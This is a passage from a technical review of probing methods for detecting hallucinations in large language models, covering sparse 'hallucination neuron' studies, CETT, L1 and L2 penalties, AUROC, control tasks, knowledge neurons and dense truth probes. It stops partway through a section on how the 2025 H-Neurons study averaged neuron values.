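# Sparse probing for factuality and hallucination in large language models: what the probes find, how they mislead, and how their claims are checked

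## Neurons, probes and the scores used to judge them

Sparse probing is a method for finding a small set of units inside a neural network whose activity predicts some property of the network's input or output. In research on large language models, that property is often whether an answer is true. These models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent answers that are factually wrong or unsupported. To predict when this happens, researchers record a model's internal activity while it answers many questions, label each answer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the hallucinated answers from the correct ones. The model itself stays unchanged. A sparse probe gives weight to only a few of the units it receives, while a dense probe may give weight to all of them.

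*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations. If so few neurons were responsible for hallucinations, engineers could monitor them for warnings or reduce their activity. Studies published in 2026 have tested how far the claim holds. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which leaves the largest commercial systems untested.

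### Inside a feed-forward block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. The neurons studied in this literature are in the feed-forward block.

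In the original transformer the block was plain: multiply the vector by a matrix, set negative results to zero, multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with a gate, which need three matrices. One of them, SwiGLU, spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma 3 models use a close relative with a different activation function, GELU, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes. Leaving out details of normalisation, all of these blocks compute

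$$z = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}\,z$$

Two matrices each multiply the input vector x, producing two longer lists of equal length. The activation function φ is applied to one of them, the gate list, and pushes most of its negative values close to zero. The block then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙) to give z. The down-projection, W_down, brings z back to the width of the input, and the block adds the result, h, to the token's running vector.

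Neuron j is the j-th entry of z. If its gate value is 2.0 and its value in the other list is −0.5, GELU turns 2.0 into about 1.95, and the neuron's activation is 1.95 × −0.5, or about −0.98. If the gate value were −3, GELU would return about −0.004, and the activation would be close to zero whatever the value in the other list. The neuron affects the rest of the model only through its column of W_down, which the block multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. A strongly active neuron therefore changes little if its column has a small norm, so Gao and colleagues give their probe a measure of each neuron's relative contribution, called CETT, instead of the raw activation. A neuron's value is also computed anew at every token, so a study must choose which tokens to average over to get one number per neuron for each answer.

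A model's neuron count is its number of layers multiplied by its intermediate width. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists 34 layers and an intermediate width of 10,240 for Gemma 3 4B, which gives 348,160 neurons, so 0.1% is 348 neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same total. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines neurons the same way and lists 80 layers of 28,672 neurons for Llama 3.1 70B, or about 2.3 million in total.

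### How an answer comes to count as a hallucination

The simplest labelling rule is a string match. Researchers ask the model a question with a known answer, remove capitals and punctuation from the reply, and check whether the reference answer appears in it. This can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong because it lacks the reference string, or a wrong reply as correct because it mentions the right name in passing. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors against ROUGE labels and against labels from a language model to see how much the choice of labels alone changes their results.

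A second language model can also act as judge and grade the reply. This handles paraphrase better, but the judge can also err. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, checked a GPT-4 judge on 200 examples, and it matched the consensus of three human annotators in 97% of them. Many studies skip such a check, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) assembled 900 human-annotated pairs to audit automatic labels for open-domain questions. Label errors can raise or lower a detector's measured performance. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran experiments with 15% of labels wrong. When a language model had supplied the labels, detectors built on language models looked better than they were, while random errors made detectors look worse.

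A single reply may be right or wrong by chance, so Gao et al. and Cavus et al. sample ten replies to each question and train only on questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. This gives cleaner examples but removes the questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

Studies label refusals differently, and the choice can affect a probe's score. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" ten times to the same question. Gao and colleagues leave that question out, because their hallucinated class includes only wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so they label the question a hallucination. A probe trained on their labels could get part of its score by recognising refusals, if the model refuses often enough. *CHORD* (2026) uses a judge with three grades (correct, hallucination, abstention) and then merges abstentions with correct answers.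 *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out more generally that a benchmark may give a confident error and an admission of uncertainty the same score, although they pose quite different risks to a user.

### Logistic regression and its two penalties

Once each answer has a label y (1 for hallucinated, 0 for correct) and a list of neuron values x₁ to x_D, logistic regression turns the list into a probability. It gives every neuron a weight, adds up the weighted values and a constant b, and passes the total through a function that runs from 0 to 1:

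$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}, \qquad t = b + \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j x_j$$

With two neurons of values 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, the total t is 1.0 and p is 0.73. Training looks for the weights that minimise the log loss over all labelled answers i:

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

A correct answer adds 0.92 to this sum if the probe assigns it p = 0.6 and 4.6 if the probe assigns it p = 0.99, so confident mistakes add the most.

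The trouble is the number of weights. Gao and colleagues train on 2,000 questions, while even Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons. With so many more neurons than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, including labels dealt out at random. Researchers restrain it by adding a penalty on the weights:

$$\text{L1:}\quad L(w) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j| \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad L(w) + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

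The two formulas treat weights near zero differently. L1 adds λ to the loss for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. A neuron's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it off zero would lower the log loss at a faster rate than λ. For most neurons it would not, so the probe is sparse. The L2 penalty depends on the square of the weight, which is much smaller than the weight itself when the weight is tiny. Almost every neuron therefore keeps some weight, and the probe is normally dense, with its reliance spread across many neurons.

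The researcher chooses λ, often by setting its inverse, C = 1/λ, in software. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights, so the number of "hallucination neurons" found in a model depends partly on that choice. L1 selection is also unstable when neurons are strongly correlated, since the probe can use one in place of another.

### AUROC, worked by hand

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Six answers are enough to compute it:

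| Answer | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.7 |
| C | correct | 0.6 |
| D | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| E | correct | 0.3 |
| F | correct | 0.2 |

Three hallucinated answers (A, B and D) and three correct ones (C, E and F) make nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. A and B score above all three correct answers, while D scores above E and F but below C. The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

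Accuracy on the same six answers is lower, at four out of six, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe misses D and wrongly flags C. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.89. Every score would then fall below 0.5, though, and accuracy would drop to three out of six. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore still need a new cut-off for new data.

A probe that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and so does one that gives every answer the same score. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones, so the reader has to know which class a study treats as positive. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, a value above 0.5 means correct answers tend to score higher on a feature than incorrect ones.

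Some studies report an AUROC gap, which is the AUROC minus a reference value, so the size of the gap depends on the reference. Cavus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.811 as a gap of +0.311 because their reference is a baseline that always predicts the more common class and so scores 0.5. A probe can score far above this baseline and still add little to the information already available from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much harder reference, a detector built from all the output-side information available when the model answers. Adding the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass between its layers) to this detector raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

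### Recall, uncertainty and falsity

Even a high AUROC does not show what a probe detects. Its score might track whether the answer is false, which is what the label is supposed to record, but it might instead track whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question, or how uncertain the model is between several answers. The three often occur together, so they are hard to separate.

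*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats recall and falsity as separate properties of an answer. In its example, a model strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago, and recalling that link gives a correct answer about where he studied but a false one about where he was born. A model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has nothing to recall and is guessing. To sort real errors into these two types, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. They labelled an error "associated" with the subject if the probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. On LLaMA-3-8B this gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

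Detectors did well on the unassociated errors, with AUROCs of roughly 0.86 to 0.93 on LLaMA. On the associated errors they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. They chose the threshold that separates the two types of error themselves, and they tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the difference is too large for the exact threshold to explain.

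A pooled score can hide this. When two types of error are scored against the same set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each type is. Associated errors make up 16% of the errors above, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the rest would score 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85 overall and look like a good detector of falsehood. The share of associated errors also varies with the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, about 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so more than a quarter of the errors were of the type that detectors tend to miss.

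Uncertainty is easier to measure directly. Researchers sample several answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they vary. Ten answers split evenly between two cities have an entropy of one bit. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method catches only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations. If a model wrongly answers "Chicago" all ten times, the entropy is zero. Semantic entropy probes, which *KA2L* (2026) describes, predict the entropy from hidden states without the repeated sampling, so they measure uncertainty even when people use them to flag hallucinations.

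The confidence a model states in words is another separate quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction that predicts accuracy inside a model was nearly at right angles to the direction behind its stated confidence.

The ten-sample filter may reintroduce uncertainty as a confound, because ten correct replies to a question all give the same answer, while ten wrong replies can all differ. A probe trained on the two groups could then succeed just by detecting how much the answers vary, and readers could not tell this from its AUROC on similar data.

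### Four claims that need separate evidence

When a paper announces neurons for some behaviour, it may be making up to four claims.

The weakest claim is that the probe detects the behaviour. The evidence for it is a good AUROC on held-out questions, compared with a stated baseline.

A stronger claim is that the selected units are stable, meaning that a new fit on slightly different data returns much the same neurons. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number in either:

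$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one fit selects neurons 3, 7, 12 and 20 and another selects 7, 12 and 31, they share two neurons out of five and J is 0.4. Two sets of ten score only 8/12, or 0.67, even when they have eight members in common. Two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons share 0.0003 neurons on average, so two fits can share far more neurons than chance would explain and still differ in most of their members.

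A probe's selected units are unique if no other small set would work equally well. A selection can be stable without being unique. Suppose two neurons have almost identical activations, but one is slightly less noisy. An L1 probe might choose the cleaner one every time, yet removing it would barely reduce the probe's performance after refitting, because the probe could use the other neuron instead. Researchers can check uniqueness by looking for unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, or by removing the selected neurons and refitting the probe.

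The last claim is that the chosen neurons cause the behaviour. The standard test is activation scaling, in which researchers multiply the neurons' activations by a factor α while the model runs (0 removes them, 1 leaves them unchanged) and see whether its answers change. Disturbing any group of neurons may damage a model a little, so the test needs a comparison group, such as random neurons from the same layers. Even after a positive result, other neurons might have the same effect.

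Cavus and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate detection separately from localisation, the claim that particular units, and not others, carry the behaviour. This advice is sound for all four claims, because a strong result on one is poor evidence for the next.

### Control tasks and the question of use

The concern that a probe can detect information without showing what causes a model's behaviour predates the work on hallucination. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representation or the probe's own capacity to learn. They tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever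 the word appeared. These tags have no grammatical basis, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the hidden-layer probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

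*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes the use of control tasks to judge probes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible explanation in the paper is that a representation may itself contain what the random task needs, so success on that task is not due only to the probe.

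A more practical difficulty for hallucination research is that the original design assigns labels to words, while the truth of an answer is a property of a whole sentence. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is unclear how to extend the design to such properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to adapt it. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to a successful answer, which depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance. In a hallucination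 study, shuffling labels within each topic would similarly control for topic.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the model is finished and that nothing connects the probe's results to how the model uses the information. He cites work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models.

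Experiments that directly test whether a model uses the information a probe finds have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states and improved its performance on examples that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the model was using what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and found that removing a property that a probe could read easily did not always do the model much harm.

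## Earlier probes for facts and truthfulness, 2022 to 2025

Before the work on hallucination neurons, researchers looked for single neurons that correspond to particular facts and concepts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed sparse probing for this purpose. They applied it to more than 100 features of text, from the programming language of a file to the occupation of a person. They also looked for a neuron that signals falsehood but found none.

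### Probing with at most k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier limited to at most k neurons, a number that the researcher sets directly instead of through an L1 penalty. The difficulty is choosing which k neurons to use. The largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons in each layer, and these can form about 730 billion different sets of three, so nobody can try them all. For each feature and each layer, Gurnee and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

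1. Collect text in which some tokens have the feature and others do not, and record the neurons' activations.
2. Discard all but the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes. This step only saves computation.
3. Rank the remaining neurons by some measure of importance and keep the top k.
4. Fit a new logistic regression on those k neurons and test it on held-out data.
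5. Repeat with other values of k.

If the score is high at k = 1 and hardly rises as k increases, a single neuron carries most of the information a linear probe can use. If the score keeps rising, the information is spread over many neurons.

The table lists six ways of choosing the neurons, with an F1 score for each. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the feature) and recall (the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags). The scores are averages over models and features, taken from the best-scoring layer.

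| Selection method | How it chooses neurons | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No ranking | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | Gap between the two class averages | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | Variation between classes relative to variation within them | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | How much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
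| L1 | Size of each weight in an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | Exact search for the best set of k | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Optimal sparse probing fits a support vector machine, another type of linear classifier, with at most k non-zero weights. Its cutting-plane algorithm gradually raises a lower bound on the loss that any set of k neurons could achieve. When the bound reaches the loss of the best set found so far, this proves that no better set exists. The proof covers only the neurons included in the search, which Gurnee and colleagues limited to 50. The search also often hit its one-minute limit when k was large. To test many values of k, they used a seventh method, adaptive thresholding, which starts with a large probe, then repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights and refits.

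The exact search scores almost no higher than the difference in means, which takes a fraction of a second to compute. Even eight random neurons reach 0.755, although this baseline may be inflated if they also came from the filtered 1,024. The methods may have reached similar scores with different neurons, so none of the sets need be unique.

### People, facts and falsehoods

The study used seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. Their feed-forward blocks have no gate, so a neuron's activation is the output of the GELU function.

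To study facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues took names from Wikidata, along with each person's gender, occupation, sport or political party, and whether the person was alive. They found these names in ordinary text and probed the activations at the surname, because a first name can reveal gender. No name appeared more than three times in a dataset, so a probe could not do well by recognising a few famous people. They found individual neurons that tracked gender and others that tracked whether a person was alive. Larger models generally needed fewer neurons to represent these kinds of facts.

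Gurnee and colleagues hypothesised that a dedicated neuron might distinguish true from false completions of factual sentences in a dataset called CounterFact, but probes with few neurons performed poorly. Performance kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected a reaction to unexpected text rather than falsehood itself. Their filter also passes exactly 1,024 neurons, so performance may have stopped rising only because there were no more neurons to add. The result does not directly contradict *H-Neurons*, because 0.1% of a model's neurons can still be several hundred, and the CounterFact completions were not the model's own answers.

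The researchers also found that setting individual fact neurons to zero had very little effect when the model classified people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. Earlier layers may already have computed the fact, or other neurons may have compensated for the missing one. Removing neurons that respond to a whole context had a clearer effect, at least in small models. Zeroing a single French-language neuron raised loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

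### Why one neuron is rarely one concept

Gurnee and colleagues give several warnings about naming a neuron after the feature a probe was trained to find. One is that the probe's result depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron that responds to all political content would be mistaken for a politician neuron. If the dataset contrasts them with random words, a neuron that responds to any person would be mistaken for one.

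A neuron may also respond to many unrelated things. One neuron in the smallest model separated the phrase "prime factors" from similar phrases almost perfectly, but in a larger body of text it also activated for a wide variety of other phrases. This can happen when a model represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features then share neurons, and a group of neurons can identify a feature that none of them identifies alone. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to much else, but the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost completely from the other text tested. Later studies used sparse autoencoders to look for features that single neurons do not isolate, including ones that distinguish known from unknown entities.

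A neuron can score highly on the probing data and still respond to more than the feature being probed. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in raw text. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to lower the score. Other neurons seemed to respond to athletes in a particular sport. When the researchers averaged these neurons' activations over the whole vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything connected with the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

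A probe may need several neurons to predict a category even without superposition. For example, a model could represent living female soccer players with three separate neurons, one each for being alive, gender and sport. A probe would then predict the category badly from one neuron and well from all three, even though each neuron has its own clear meaning.

The most relevant warning for hallucination neurons is that a sparse probe may leave out an important neuron that duplicates one already selected. Gurnee and colleagues say that finding all the important neurons requires iterative pruning, which is repeated removal and refitting.

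### Knowledge neurons and the objection from grammar

Dai and colleagues had taken a different route to single neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They trained no probe. They gave a model fill-in-the-blank prompts about facts, such as the capital of Canada, and measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the probability of the correct word. The attribution score for neuron i is

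$$\alpha_i = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\gamma$$

Here w̄ᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(v) is the probability of the correct word when the neuron's activation is v. As written, the formula equals P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0), the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero. If a model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15.

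Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. These interventions provide causal evidence, which probing cannot. However, the drop after suppression is not very surprising, because the attribution score already selects neurons for their effect on that probability.

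Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. Their main example used BERT, an earlier language model, and 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a determiner agrees with its noun ("those horses" against "that horses"). One neuron had a high attribution score for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing either neuron also shifted the probabilities of other words that express number.

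The search can find neurons for grammatical number as easily as for facts, so finding a few neurons is poor evidence that they store knowledge. The number found is also small partly because of the method. In the procedure that Niu and colleagues follow, researchers adjust the share of prompts on which a neuron must score highly until between two and five neurons remain.

The edits' failures are stronger evidence against the idea of stored knowledge. Changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifted output probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model ranked first. Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits a model's feed-forward weights instead of its activations. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should carry over to the statement that Canada's capital is Rome, and an edit to a fact about toothache should carry over to "tooth pain". ROME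 failed both types of test. The researchers conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which affect the wording of an answer, rather than knowledge in the usual sense. Their results do not rule out that facts depend on particular neurons in some other way.

### Dense probes for truth

A dense probe uses the model's whole hidden state, so there is no need to choose neurons. The best-known early example for truthfulness is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). The model reads a prewritten statement, and the probe predicts whether the statement is true.

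*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes SAPLMA as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate version for each of five layers, from the middle to the last, in two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which statements are true within one topic.

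According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that, despite this precaution, the probe failed on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained it only on affirmative ones. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should also work on statements containing the word "not". The same paper describes linear classifiers that, when trained on both types of statement, generalised to both on new topics.

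Hallucination detection also has to work on text the model writes itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets. They labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, usually by automatic rules, and excluded refusals. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at a single token and chose the layer using validation data.

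They found that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and a probe that reads the last token of the reply may miss much of the signal at "Hartford". A separately prompted language model finds the exact answer in each reply. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, pronoun resolution (Winobias) and mathematics.

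| Signal | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer (no probe) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

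The gain from the exact answer token ranges from 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics to 0.02 for Llama on trivia, where the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) also scores nearly as well as the probe. A probe at the end of the question reaches an AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77 on trivia before the model has written anything. It must be using something about the question, such as how likely the model is to know the answer. Part of a later probe's AUROC could come from the same source.

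Orgad and colleagues report that a probe trained on one task worked on another only if both tasks needed similar skills, such as factual recall. Otherwise it did no better than uncertainty scores calculated from the model's outputs. They take this to mean that models encode several notions of truth. Each probe may instead have learned cues that happen to accompany errors in one kind of task.

### Dense detection in 2026

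Dense probes remain a standard tool. *LUMOS* (2026) uses SAPLMA to score the options in multiple-choice questions, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) applies plain logistic regression to 12 models. More elaborate probes have added little. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* introduces a probe that reads every layer at once and compares it with a linear probe on the last layer. When both were trained on one answer per question, the new probe's AUROC, averaged over three question-answering tasks, was 0.001 to 0.025 higher in five models. On the newest model, Llama 3.1 8B, a simple measure of output entropy beat both probes.

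A larger comparison shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, most based on activations and a few on outputs alone. Their version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token in one layer, simpler than the original network. It scored 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, and averaged 0.88 across 12 models. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from retrieved passages, it scored 0.46 with Llama 3.3 70B.

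According to the paper's text, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none was significantly better than chance. In its results table, however, a probe based on how much activations vary over ten sampled replies scores 0.78, and another method, PRISM, scores 0.39. The stated range therefore fits most of the methods, but not all.

The RAGTruth scores are also imprecise. The benchmark sample has 500 answers, and the stated split reserves 100 of them for testing. On a test set of that size with RAGTruth's class proportions, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. The ranking of methods within that range means little, and the test could miss a weak but real signal.

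The high HaluBench score could have causes other than a good internal signal of hallucination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include a control that compares only the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers, without using the model. It scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their results table, about two-thirds of the way from chance to the supervised probe's 0.91, though a diagram in the same paper puts it near 0.50. An automated judge labelled HaluBench, whereas human experts labelled RAGTruth, and automated labels can inflate the scores of detectors built on language models. The kind of error may also matter, because an unsupported detail can take up only a few words of a long reply based on retrieved passages, and a probe that reads only the last token could easily miss it.

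Benchmarks that place the answers in the prompt are even less reliable. Four of the six in the comparison do this, showing the model both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of them, HaluEval, the text-only control reaches 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested their own supervised probe, DRIFT, which reads differences between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. DRIFT also transferred poorly between the two benchmarks that do not place answers in the prompt, scoring only 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench.

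The RAGTruth results leave open the possibility that activations carry information about unsupported statements. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a dense linear probe to detect sentences that a source text does not support, and obtained F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two collections of news articles. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the test sentences under two separate instructions, either to stay faithful to the article or to add an unsupported detail, so the two groups may have differed in style as well as accuracy. The probe's F1 fell to 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one. RAGTruth is closer to how people use these models because its errors arose during ordinary generation.

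## The 2025 study that named hallucination neurons

A dense probe can detect information about errors in a model's hidden state, but it does not identify which units carry that information. Gao and colleagues tried to identify them in December 2025. They asked whether a small set of neurons can predict hallucinations, how those neurons affect the model's behaviour, and whether they exist before the model learns to follow instructions. They called the neurons they found H-Neurons. Their study covers six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

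### From trivia questions to answer tokens

The training questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions that mostly have short answers. Each model answered each question ten times at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Gao and colleagues kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing.

This filter removes chance errors, but it also makes the two groups of questions differ in other ways. A model is more likely to answer correctly ten times out of ten when the subject is well known, so the correct group probably contains more famous people and places than the wrong group. A neuron that responds to familiar names could help separate the groups even if it carried no information about whether a particular answer is true. Gao and colleagues use a less filtered test set, with one sampled reply per question,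 which weakens this shortcut but does not remove it.

Gao and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the exact answer in each reply, because Orgad and colleagues had found that information about errors is concentrated there.

### CETT: one neuron's contribution to its block

Gao and colleagues then measured how much each neuron contributed at each token. They used CETT ("cumulative errors of tail truncation"), a measure from research on making language models more efficient. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how many neurons a model could skip without changing its output much. To compute CETT for a feed-forward block, they added together the neuron outputs that fell below some threshold and divided the size of the sum by the size of the block's whole output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by only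 about 1%.

Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to a single neuron, so the measure is no longer cumulative and there is no tail to truncate. For neuron j at token t,

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2}, \qquad h_t^{(j)} = W_{\text{down}}\, z_t^{(j)}$$

Here z_t^(j) is the block's list of activations with every entry except the j-th set to zero. Multiplying it by the down-projection gives h_t^(j), the part of the block's output that comes from neuron j alone. The whole output is h_t, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

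The numerator is the absolute value of the neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its column in the down-projection. If the activation is −0.98 and the column has length 0.5, the neuron contributes a vector of length 0.49. If the block's whole output has length 14, the CETT is 0.49/14, or 0.035.

Gao and colleagues describe this ratio as the fraction of the information flow that is due to the neuron. That is only loosely true, because vectors can cancel. If one neuron adds 3 along some direction, another subtracts 2 along it, and nothing else is active, the output has length 1 and the two neurons have CETTs of 3 and 2, both above 1. CETT also drops the sign of the activation. Activations of +0.98 and −0.98 push the model's running vector in opposite directions, but both give a CETT of 0.035.

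All neurons in a block also have the same denominator at a given token. If the block's output vector has a smaller norm when the model is guessing, the CETTs of all its neurons rise together, even if their activations haven't changed. This adds to the correlation between neurons, which makes an L1 probe's choice among them less reliable.

A reply has many tokens, so the researchers average the values. They compute one average over the answer tokens, A, and another over all the remaining tokens in the set T:

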